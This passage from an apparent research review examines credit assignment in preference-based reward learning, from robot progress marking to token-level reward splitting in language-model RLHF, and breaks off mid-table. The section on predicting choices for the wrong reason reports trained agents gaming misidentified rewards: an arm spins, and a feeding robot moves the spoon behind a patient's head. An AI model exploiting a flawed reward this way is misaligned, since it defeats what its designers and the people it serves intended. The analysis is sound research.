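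For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Mahmud and colleagues show that each choice between two random explanations halves the range of possible rewards on average. Removing a share *x* of the range therefore takes

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x}$$

choices, so seven are enough to remove 99%. Real explanations aren't random, as Mahmud and colleagues point out, so the actual number could be higher.

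It also matters whether the explanation shows a direction. A saliency map uses absolute values, so it shows that dogs matter but not whether the car should stop for them or speed up. In the dog-walking task, agents scored −4.19 with trajectory rankings alone and −2.01 when feedback on signed explanations was added. The best possible score was −2.00. With feedback on saliency maps, they scored −15.6, much worse than with rankings alone. Karalus's explanation also uses absolute values, so a mark on the wall shows only that the wall matters. The direction has to come from the preference label, which applies only to the clip as a whole.

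*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators choose which features to compare. For each pair of trajectories, they name features such as speed or carefulness and pick a winner on each. One trajectory can win on speed and lose on safety, which removes much of the ambiguity of an overall choice. Across six robot tasks, the method beat others based on success labels or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points, though part of this gain may come from the policy, which also receives the separate scores. However, the score for each feature is still an equally weighted sum over the whole trajectory, so a low carefulness score doesn't show which movement was careless.

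### Marking moments in long recordings

Most recent work on marking moments comes from robotics, where tasks can last several minutes. Annotators in this work judge progress instead of giving preferences. In *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they mark where each part of a task ends and which stretches went badly. They label a bad stretch "suboptimal" if the robot was clumsy, such as by holding a screw at the wrong angle, and "regressed" if it lost progress, such as by dropping the screw.

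Fixed rules turn these marks into a score for every frame. If a robot has completed six of the nine steps in assembling a model aeroplane and is halfway through the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops a screw, its progress falls to 6/9, then rises again as it recovers. The marks show when something went wrong and how badly, so the system doesn't have to guess how to divide one judgement among thousands of frames.

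To test the marks separately from their own model, Cao and colleagues trained an existing reward model on these scores. They gave it two frames from the same part of the task in different recordings, one well executed and one poorly executed. It ranked them correctly 84% of the time for the aeroplane and 87% for a model car, compared with 64% and 76% when trained on its original type of target. In another test, robots learned from recordings that had all ended in success, so the outcomes couldn't show which actions were useful. Giving more weight to actions that increased predicted progress raised success from 6 to 9 out of 12 trials on the aeroplane and from 5 to 8 on the car, though these samples are small.

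In *HELP* (2026), annotators mark frames where progress starts, stalls, reverses or recovers. They can add an explanation and point to the relevant part of the image. Software suggests frames, but annotators can change them. Annotators read the instruction first because the same movement may be progress on one task and harmful on another.

Researchers can even get the timing without asking for it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses 876 trajectories in which people supervising a robot arm stepped in to correct it, and turns the timing of each correction into preferences about the behaviour before and after it. A correction shows roughly when something went wrong, but not what it was. It also comes late, because people need time to notice and react. Guan and colleagues allowed for reaction time by applying each judgement to the frames shown between 2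 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

### Is the extra time worth it?

Richer feedback takes longer to give, so it should be compared with the plain judgements people could have given in the same time. Guan and colleagues made this comparison on the driving game Enduro. In 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,405 plain judgements or 2,026 judgements with boxes around the relevant objects, and the agents trained with boxes did significantly better. The boxes took little extra time because software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so trainers only had to remove the irrelevant ones. The comparison used only three runs of each method.

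Marking stretches of video seems to take more work. Cao and colleagues had 12 annotators label 100 recordings, and two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the rules.

| What annotators provided | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores as numbers | 2.6 | 76% |
| Ends of subtasks | 1.1 | 96% |
| Stretches that went badly | 1.4 | 90% |
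| Both kinds of mark | 1.5 | 90% |

People marked events faster and more reliably than they gave numerical scores. But they could follow the rules and still misreport what influenced their judgements, and the reviewers couldn't check whether they had.

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took about four seconds per comparison. If marks add 19% to that time, as Guan's boxes did, 700 comparisons with marks take roughly as long as 830 without. If people mark two two-second clips at the rate in the last row of the table, each comparison takes another six seconds, and 700 take roughly as long as 1,750 without marks. Karalus gave both methods 700 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether marks would be worth the extra time.

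The answer also depends on how much information additional comparisons would add. A comparison answers one yes-or-no question, so it provides at most one bit, while an accurate mark on one step out of 50 can provide up to 5.6 bits. Additional comparisons may also be redundant. In Mahmud and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for simple rewards and 1,024 for more complex ones, because further trajectories from the same source contained no new situations.

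Sometimes a better training method can replace the extra feedback. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" to explain each choice. They trained the model to predict the tags as well as the preferences. They also tried penalising large rewards and sudden changes in reward, which requires nothing from the annotator. They added the learned reward to a task reward at one of two strengths. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, followed by the percentage of blind comparisons in which three judges preferred the agent.

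| Training | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67 / 33 | 65 / 23 |
| With reasons | 73 / 65 | 68 / 67 |
| With penalties | 75 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| With both | 78 / 67 | 73 / 80 |

Reasons helped in every case without penalties. But penalties alone did better than reasons alone, and adding reasons to the penalties improved success at one penalty strength and reduced it at the other. The tags describe the whole clip, so this result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from marking individual steps. But it does mean that a study of step-level marks should include a baseline with similar penalties.

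### Do people know why they chose?

Asking people for reasons assumes that they know them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

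Annotators could also mark a step that sounds like a good reason when something else, such as which clip was on the left, decided their choice. The shoppers, though, were choosing between identical stockings, so they had no good reason to report. A person who rejects a clip because the robot fell over can probably say so. People's explanations are likely to be less reliable when two clips are similar, which is also when explanations would help the model most.

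Unreliable marks can still be useful. Suppose people preferred the maze clip either because of its key or because of the wall in the other clip, and we think the two reasons are equally likely. If annotators mark the true reason 70% of the time and the other one 30%, one mark on the key raises the probability that the key was the reason from 50% to 70%. Three independent marks on the key raise it to 93%.

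Asking people to mark the states that mattered helps only if their marks depend on the true reason for their preference. If a crash is so noticeable that 70% of people mark it whether or not it influenced them, the marks contain no information about which explanation is right, and collecting more of them doesn't help. A model that treats the marks as evidence would assign high probability to the wrong reward.

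The training method also has to allow for mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues' method for simple rewards rules out every reward that contradicts any of the tester's choices. If each choice is correct 90% of the time, all seven in the earlier example are correct only 48% of the time, so the method would rule out the true reward slightly more than half the time. Their version for neural networks uses a gradual penalty instead, which tolerates mistakes better. Karalus replaces the ones and zeros of the marks with less extreme values, but an unmarked step still counts as unimportant, even if the annotator overlooked it or got tired of marking.

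How much these mistakes matter depends on what the marks are for. Someone may prefer a clip because it ends well, much as the students in Kahneman's cold-water experiment apparently favored the trial with the better ending, but mark an earlier fall when asked to think about it. That mark doesn't explain the choice, but it may be a better guide to what the agent should avoid.

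## How can learned importance be checked?

Nobody has a record of which moments decided people's preferences, so researchers can't check a method's importance weights directly. Instead, they have deleted the supposedly important steps from expert recordings, inspected the frames that a model picks out, measured how well the trained agent performs, and compared learned rewards with known ones.

### Deleting steps from expert demonstrations

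Zhang and Kashima wanted a quantitative check in addition to a few illustrative pictures. They took expert recordings of four simulated robots and ranked every state-action pair by the absolute value of the state's learned weight. They deleted the top 10%, trained a new agent by behavioural cloning (copying the actions in the remaining pairs) and measured its return. They repeated this with the top 20%, 30% and 40%. A larger drop in return means that the deleted pairs mattered more for behavioural cloning.

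For comparison, they also tried deleting random pairs and deleting the pairs with the largest learned rewards, positive or negative. They chose behavioural cloning because it ignores rewards, so a badly learned reward can't affect the result. They used only expert recordings because weaker ones contain mistakes, and deleting a mistake can improve an agent regardless of how important the state was. This excluded the Atari games, for which they had no expert recordings.

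| Robot | Random deletion | Largest absolute reward | Largest absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | No loss at 40% | Text: little effect. Caption: effective | Significant drop at 10% |
| Walker | No loss at 40% | Text: little effect. Caption: effective | Significant drop at 10% |
| Hopper | No loss at 40% | Text: effective only after 20%. Caption: not effective | Significant drop at 10% |
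| Ant | About 10% loss at 40% | Text: no result given. Caption: not effective | Drop |

Random deletion did too little harm for a shortage of data to explain the drops in the last column. The weights pick out something that a copying agent needs.

The results for absolute reward are less clear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, deleting the largest rewards had little effect on the half-cheetah and the walker. But according to the figure caption, those were the only two robots on which it did more harm than random deletion. If the caption is right, the rewards also identify useful states on half of the tasks, and the weights have less of an advantage over them. In both versions, deleting by weight harmed the agent on all four tasks.

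### What does a copying agent need?

An agent that copies an expert needs examples of the right action wherever a mistake would badly hurt its performance. In the maze, it needs the frame at the junction, where the expert turns towards the key, but not the frame in which the expert already has the key. However, a person may have preferred the clip because the expert got the key. In that case, a method that wrongly gave the junction the largest weight would do better on the removal test than one that correctly gave it to the key.

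The test also can't cover states that experts avoid. If people reject clips in which the hopper falls, the fall should have a large weight. But an expert hopper hardly ever falls, so there are almost no falls to delete.

Random deletion may also be too easy a comparison. Running is repetitive, so a random 60% of the recordings still contains plenty of examples of every posture. If we instead ranked the hopper's states by knee angle and deleted the 10% in which the knee is most bent, the agent would lose its examples of one part of every hop and would probably fall, even though nobody's preference had anything to do with knee angles. Any ranking that puts similar states together can leave a gap like this. Zhang and Kashima's weights put similar states together because a neural network computes them from the state, and a training penalty also pulls the weights of neighbouring frames towards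 each other.

The learned reward is also a function of the state, so if deleting states by reward really did little harm, holes of this kind are probably not the whole explanation. But reward is only one alternative ranking, and the paper contradicts itself about that one. A better control would rank the states with a weighting network trained on shuffled preference labels. Such a network would still group similar states but would have learned nothing about preferences. Zhang and Kashima don't report such a control.

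### Sixty frames of BeamRider

Zhang and Kashima also examined which frames their model weighted heavily in BeamRider, the spaceship game. They took 60 segments from ten recordings, half of them from the training data and half new to the model. In each segment they found the frame with the largest absolute weight, viewed it with the frames just before and after it, and sorted the results into categories.

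They judged 45 of the 60 frames (75%) to be critical to the game. The largest category, with 15 frames, showed the player's ship being destroyed. In ten frames the player had fired at enemies, and in seven an enemy blew up. The rest showed approaching enemies or more complicated fights.

The other 15 frames were failures. Seven showed the ship flying through open space, and three showed it firing a missile into open space. The remaining five showed only the screen flicker mentioned earlier, which the model had apparently learned to treat as a sign that a ship had been destroyed.

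Knowing about the flicker is useful, but the 75% is hard to interpret. The judges were the authors, who knew that their model had chosen the frames, and they didn't judge a random set of frames for comparison. If enemies are on the screen three quarters of the time, choosing frames at random would do nearly as well. On the other hand, the model must pick one frame from every segment, so it fails whenever a segment contains only open space.

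A frame that is critical to the game may also have no direct effect on the label. Zhang and Kashima's simulated annotator added up the points in each segment, and BeamRider doesn't subtract points when the player loses a ship. The frames in the largest category could therefore affect the labels only indirectly, for example because the player scores nothing while waiting for the next ship. These frames look convincing because a human player would care about them, but no human labeled the segments. Zhang and Kashima knew the points in every frame, so they could have counted how often the frames the model chose coincided with a change in the score.

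Hand-picked examples are even weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues showed attention spikes at a turn and a flip, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* plotted learned rewards for a few clips. These examples can show that a method sometimes picks sensible moments, but not how often it fails to.

### Does a successful agent have a good reward?

Most papers judge a method by the return of the agent it trains. This assumes that a bad reward would produce a bad agent, but the D4RL results of Shin and colleagues contradict that. The table shows some of their returns, averaged over three runs, for agents trained with the true reward, the average reward at every step, or zero reward at every step, and for a random policy.

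| Recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Maze, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the medium half-cheetah, an agent trained with zero reward everywhere, and so with no information about its task, reached 95% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The learning algorithm copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. With zero reward, no action turns out better than any other, so the algorithm copies them all equally. This works when the recordings already show a robot running, but it fails in the mazes, where the recordings show journeys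 between random places and the agent has to reach one particular goal.

The medium rows are better evidence than the two expert rows. Zhang and Kashima's agents scored over 11,000 on the expert half-cheetah using another algorithm, so an agent that scores 468 has failed even with the true reward.

Zhang and Kashima used all four of the half-cheetah and hopper data sets in the table, so their returns on them are little evidence of a good reward, let alone good weights. The Search-Based paper avoided D4RL for this reason and used Meta-World instead. Researchers who use D4RL could at least report the return from training with zero reward, which requires no labels.

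Even in a maze, an agent's return tests the reward, not the importance weights. Potential-based shaping can move reward from the key to the square in front of it without changing the best policy, and the Preference Transformer's agent doesn't use the weights.

Kim and colleagues again served as the evaluators when they compared anonymised recordings of agents trained with different reward models, and they preferred the agents trained with the Preference Transformer. A larger study with independent judges would give better evidence that the agents behave as people want, but it still wouldn't show which moments decided the original labels.

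### Predicting choices for the wrong reason

Another common check is whether the model predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on. A model can pass this check by relying on something that merely accompanies good behaviour, as Bewley and Lecue's reward trees did when they rewarded driving straight ahead.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons in each of three robot tasks, then trained agents on the learned rewards.

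| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, fast joint movement was very weakly correlated with high reward, so the model gave speed a small positive value. This had little effect on the test clips, where speeds were moderate. But an agent can keep spinning faster, and it eventually collected far more learned reward than it could have by reaching the target. Similarly, nearly all the feeding robot's recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, and the model learned to reward moving it further in that direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

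The learned rewards scored these bad policies above good ones, so the problem was the rewards, not the agents' training. Higher accuracy didn't reliably lead to better agents. In an experiment with noisy labels, some models that predicted 99.5% of new comparisons correctly produced worse agents than models that predicted 98.5%.

Tien and colleagues found the causes by measuring both how strongly the reward responded to each input and how much that input varied while the agent was acting. The reward responded only weakly to speed, so a researcher who looked at the first measurement alone could have dismissed it. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching arm. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the model had misused a relevant input, the distance between spoon and mouth.

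One way to look for such errors is to plant a misleading cue. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks because they thought this kind of failure was hard to detect in Atari games and simulated robots. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stands still. If the recordings show agents that walk straight to the goal and stop, calm water predicts success, but an agent trained to keep the water calm can do so by stopping anywhere.

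In a task with lava between the agent and its goal, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was large because some runs learned to reward the goal and others the misleading cue. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern across their tasks, which is a good reason not to trust weights from a single training run. Their own method, which builds a complete ranking of selected recordings, reached 17.7 with much less variation, but the statistical evidence that it improved results across the six tasks was fairly weak.

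The cue can also change after training. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer a robot arm that picked up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. When the researchers swapped the colours, the standard model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%, near the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a model that worked from images fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing the red cube. In a pushing task, the standard model's accuracy was 23% after a similar swap of background colours.

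The effect varied between tasks. In a pushing task with the same two cubes, using measurements instead of images, the standard model was still 99% accurate after the colour swap. Hwang and colleagues developed a method that uses a stated reason for each preference, in this case that the cube is larger. After the colour swap, this method raised accuracy on picking up the cube to 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, and the reasons were always true.

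The cube example also shows a limit of importance weights. Because size and colour are visible in the same frames, a method could correctly give the largest weight to the moment when the gripper closes on the cube, while the reward model responds to the wrong property of the cube. Checking only the timing of the weights would not detect this mistake.

### Comparing with a known reward

When a script provides the labels, researchers know the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it. The previous comparisons for Meta-World used the distribution of rewards or how closely the two rewards matched at each step. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions but ignores differences that never change the best policy.

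The result depended on the states used for the comparison. On states from the training recordings, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels. On states that agents reached while training on the learned rewards, the rewards from noisy labels were further from it. EPIC also ignores potential shaping, so it treats a reward at the key and a reward on the square in front of it as the same. That makes sense for comparing policies, but it means EPIC can't test which state deserves the credit.

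None of these measures can show that a method has found human importance weights, because the script weighs every step equally. A method might assign a weight of 3 to a fall and 0.3 to everything else. If the products of weight and reward match the true rewards, these weights are just one of many ways to split those rewards. Otherwise, the method has modeled the script incorrectly. Neither result is evidence about people. A method that correctly assumed people follow the peak-end rule could even score worse than the standard model in such a test, because the script doesn't follow that rule.

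A scripted teacher that weights steps unequally would make a better test. B-Pref's "myopic" teacher is one example. Tien and colleagues used a milder version, in which a step 50 places from the end counts about 61% as much as the final one. They wanted to see how much flawed labels harm the agent, but researchers could also use such teachers to check whether a method recovers the weights.

The planted weights would have to depend on a step's position or on the rest of the clip. If a script triples the influence of every fall, its labels are identical to those of a script that weights all steps equally but penalizes falls three times as much. A script that follows the peak-end rule avoids this problem, at least for models whose reward depends only on the current state. Zhang and Kashima's model would fail the test because it can't represent the rule, while the Preference Transformer could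 in principle pass. Passing would show that a method can find unequal weights when they exist, but measuring people's weights would still require data from people.

### Changing the clip and asking again

If a moment decided which of two clips people preferred, changing that moment should change their preference. A researcher could take a pair of clips that people have already compared, delete or alter the moment with the largest weight, and show the new pair to people who haven't seen the original. The researcher would then measure how much the share of people who prefer the same clip changes.

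When people compare maze clips A (corridor, key, corridor) and B (corridor, corridor, wall), 88% choose A. Replacing the key with plain corridor should lower that share to about 50% if they choose A for its key, but leave it at 88% if they choose A because B hits the wall. With about 22 people for each version of the pair, a test at the usual 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 50%. Having the same chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 80% would take about 330 people per version.

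The size of the change also matters. In the earlier Preference Transformer example, the key had a weight of 0.7, and dropping it lowered the clip's score from 1.5 to 0.33. The model would then predict that 70% of people still prefer the clip. If the actual figure were 86%, the weight would be misleading even though the share had fallen as predicted. Researchers could compare predicted and actual changes over many pairs.

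The test needs a control, because people may dislike any clip with an odd jump in it. The researcher should make the same kind of change at a moment with a low weight, and ideally also at the moment with the most movement, which people might pick out as important without a model. The weights are informative only if changing the highly weighted moment affects people's preferences more than changing either of the others.

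Some moments are hard to remove cleanly. If a researcher cuts the moment the ant flips over but leaves the frames of it lying on its back, viewers will still know that it flipped. In a simulator, the researcher can go back to just before the flip and choose a different action, but this may also change everything that follows. If the ant flips twice, deleting one flip may make no difference because the other is reason enough to reject the clip. The researcher would have to remove each flip separately and then both together.

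Changing one property at a time can answer questions that deletion can't. For example, recolouring the larger cube while keeping its size, then asking people to choose again, would show whether they care about the colour. Hwang and colleagues made this kind of change to test reward models, and Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge clips with altered steps. Neither group asked people to choose again, nor did Zhang and Kashima, Kim and colleagues, or the Search-Based paper.

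This test has an advantage over asking people to mark the important steps, because they only have to choose again and don't need to know why they chose a clip. Their answers are ordinary preference labels, so researchers can add them to the training data to help separate the key from the wall. But they should keep some altered pairs out of training to check the new weights.

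## How does the problem appear in reward models for language models?

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the complete answer. Each action adds its token to the text, so the current state and action fully determine the next state. A person then compares two answers to the same prompt. The recipe behind InstructGPT treats the complete answer as a single action. This coarser description of the same process obscures the question of which words people liked.

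Suppose a prompt asks for a three-word film review, and each word counts as one token. A person prefers "Slow but moving" to "Fine I guess". The person may have liked the word "moving" or the balance of good and bad, or may only have disliked the vagueness of "Fine I guess".

### One score for the whole answer

In control tasks, the reward model gives every step a reward and adds them up. The usual reward model for language instead gives a single score, r(*x*, *y*), to the whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry formula compares the scores of two answers directly, so the model doesn't have to divide a score among the words or assume that they all count equally. Because it scores the answer as a whole, it could also learn something like the peak-end rule.

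The problem returns when developers use this score to train the language model. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the probability of each token. In an answer with *T* tokens, the reward for token *t* is

$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

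The logarithm penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the language model before this stage of training. This penalty applies at every token, but all the information about what people like comes from the reward at the last token.

To work out which tokens helped, PPO trains another network, the *critic*, to predict the final score from the text so far. If we look one token ahead and leave out the penalty, the credit for a token is its reward plus the change in the critic's prediction:

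$$A_t=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose "Slow but moving" scores 2. A perfect critic predicts 1 from the prompt alone, 0 after "Slow" and 0.5 after "Slow but". The three words then get credits of −1, 0.5 and 1.5, so a perfect critic would solve the problem using only the final score. A new critic that predicts 0 everywhere gives credits of 0, 0 and 2. PPO also includes later steps when it calculates each token's credit, which passes the final score back to earlier tokens. With a poor critic, however, those tokens receive it whether or not they helped.

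Several methods therefore split the final score among the tokens before PPO uses it. These methods resemble return redistribution in control tasks, except that the score already exists and the reward model doesn't change.

### Sharing the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split the score according to the reward model's own attention. Most reward models are transformers, so the attention weights are available at almost no extra cost. The method takes the last layer, averages over its parallel attention calculations, and rescales the weights on the answer's tokens so that they add up to 1. Each token then receives

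$$\tilde r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,y).$$

With made-up weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the three words of the review get 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4.

The weights are always positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. "Slow" gets a reward here even if it made the review worse, and a good phrase in a bad answer gets a penalty. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It can also be hard to interpret where the attention falls. In an example from a later paper, much of the credit for a film review went to its final full stop.

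### Scoring the answer as it grows

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model's score for the unfinished answer instead. A token's reward is the amount by which it changes that score:

$$\tilde r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1}).$$

The reward model processes text from left to right, so a single pass gives a score after every token. Each word's reward is the change in score when that word is added. Suppose the score is 0 for the prompt alone, −1 after "Slow", 0 after "Slow but" and 2 after the third and last word. The three words then get rewards of −1, 1 and 2. Unlike attention, this method can penalise a word in an answer that is good overall.

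A reward model trained on comparisons of complete answers can give poor scores to unfinished text such as "Slow but", because nothing in its training requires those scores to be sensible. The scores also differ from a critic's predictions, which take into account how the language model is likely to continue.

### Averaging over every order

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the score by *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to share a group's earnings among its members. The calculation adds the words to an empty answer in every possible order and averages the change in score that each word brings. For *N* words, the share of word *i* is

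$$\text{SV}_i=\sum_{S\,\subseteq\,\text{others}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big],$$

where *v*(*S*) is the score of an answer that contains only the words in *S*, with blanks in place of the rest. Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

| Words in the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Slow | −1 |
| but | 0 |
| moving | 3 |
| Slow, but | 0 |
| Slow, moving | 1 |
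| but, moving | 3 |
| Slow, but, moving | 2 |

Three words have six possible orders. Adding "Slow" changes the score by −1, −1, 0, −2, −1 and −1 in them, so its Shapley value is −1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "but" and 2.5 for "moving". All the methods so far split the same score of 2:

| Method | Slow | but | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last token | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
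| Attention | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Change in score (RED) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values (SCAR) | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A 20-word answer has more than a million subsets of words, so SCAR usually uses phrases or sentences as its units instead of single words. It also uses an approximation that treats neighbouring groups as blocks, which reduces the computation from exponential to quadratic in the number of units. Even so, 1,000 training steps on a summarisation task took 48 GPU hours with single tokens, compared with 7 GPU hours with phrases.

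The reward model also has to score text with many gaps, which resembles its training data even less than an unfinished answer does. Cao and colleagues note that the method may not suit rewards that depend only on a final result, such as the answer to a maths problem.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Every row of the last table adds up to 2. PPO tries to maximise the expected total reward, usually without discounting later tokens, so a split that preserves every answer's total leaves each policy's expected return, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. Cao and colleagues use this argument to prove that SCAR preserves the best policy.

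RED gives a slightly different total, because the changes in score add up to r(*x*, *y*) minus the score of the prompt alone. That score is the same for every answer to a prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. This is potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best policies the same. The potential is the reward model's score for the text so far, and it drops to 0 once the answer is complete.

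Chan and colleagues also use potential shaping in their proof. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. This depends on how the answer will end, so it is a function of the current text only if the language model always continues in the same way. The simpler argument about totals avoids this difficulty and leads to the same conclusion, but it requires the shares to replace all or part of the final reward. Adding them on top of the full reward would double the score relative to the penalty for drifting, which would change the best policy under the combined objective.

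In their appendix, Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that potential shaping leaves every token's credit unchanged if the critic is exact. In the film review, RED gives "Slow" a reward of −1 immediately, so an exact critic now predicts 1 from the remaining words instead of 0. The credit for "Slow" is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, the same as before. RED would therefore make no difference to training with an exact critic, and any benefit must come from making the critic easier to train or from reducing noise. Chan and colleagues found that the critic's error fell much faster with their attention-based rewards.

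The guarantee also holds even when a split isn't sensible. A reward of −100 for "Slow" and 102 for "moving" would preserve the best policy just as well. To see how much errors matter, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and corrected the total at the last token. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens, training did better than with the final score alone. This tolerance for errors is useful for training a model, but it makes good training results weak evidence that the method found the right words.

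### How much does the split matter?

Each method can usefully be compared with giving every token an equal share of the reward, which uses no information about which tokens mattered. Chan et al. and Cao et al. both made this comparison on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and replies to instructions. The scores come from the reward model.

| Experiment | Last token only | Equal shares | Proposed method |
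|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Attention: summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Attention: replies | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR: film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR: summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR: replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Chan and colleagues got most of their improvement on replies from equal shares, so their attention weights added little there. In the SCAR experiments, equal shares made the replies worse but the film reviews better, the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found, although both teams used the same implementation for these two tasks. One team averaged the scores during training and the other tested the finished models, which may explain part of the disagreement. SCAR clearly beats equal shares on all three tasks, which is better evidence that its split contains useful information.

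The reward model can be wrong, so a high score doesn't guarantee a better answer. Language models acting as judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training 61% of the time, and its replies 56% of the time. Both advantages are much smaller than you would expect from the reward model's scores for summaries.

The same gap appears in the results for RED. Li and colleagues used PPO to train three language models on a question-answering data set, with and without RED. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

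| Language model | Score, PPO | Score, RED | GPT-4, PPO | GPT-4, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2 | 39 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5 |

RED raised the reward model's score every time, but GPT-4's judgments showed a clear improvement only for the oldest model. With the two newer ones, RED won more comparisons and also lost more. The paper calls the data set's labels human in one place, but according to its appendix, GPT-4 ranked the answers, so the table doesn't show what people prefer.

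In the same experiment, Li and colleagues tried dividing the score among tokens by attention on two models, and it did worse than plain PPO on both. They suspect that attention doesn't capture which tokens the reward model relied on. This fits the debate over whether attention explains a model's output, although their paper proposes a rival method. In Chan and colleagues' own comparison, however, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's replies 69% of the time.

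### Segments with their own rewards

A single token is often too small to judge. For example, the first half of a long word may mean nothing without the second half. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a new reward model that gives a reward to each short stretch of text instead of to each token (*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*).

To find the boundaries, they use *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. Tokens inside a phrase are fairly predictable, while the start of a new phrase usually isn't. A new segment begins wherever the entropy exceeds 1.75, which (with natural logarithms) is about the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens. The score of an answer with *T* segments is the average of their rewards:

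$$e(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t).$$

The comparisons are still between whole answers, so one judgement has to be divided among many steps, as in control tasks. The label again gives every segment in an answer an equal training signal.

It also brings back the zero-point problem. The reward model is trained on the average of an answer's segment rewards, but PPO maximises their sum. Suppose one answer has two segments worth 1 each and another has three worth 0.8 each. The averages are 1 and 0.8, so the model predicts that 55% of people will prefer the shorter answer. But the sums are 2 and 2.4, so PPO favours the longer one. If we subtract 1 from every segment's reward, the predictions stay the same, but the sums become 0 and −0.6, so PPO favours the shorter answer.

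Yin and colleagues set the zero point by subtracting from each segment's reward the average reward of segments at a similar position in the answer, then divided the result by the spread of those rewards. On AlpacaEval, a test that uses an automatic judge and corrects for length, their model won 31% of comparisons with this adjustment, 20% without it, and 17% when they used one average for all positions.

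They also compared different units, starting from the same small language model. The table gives the percentage of wins on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
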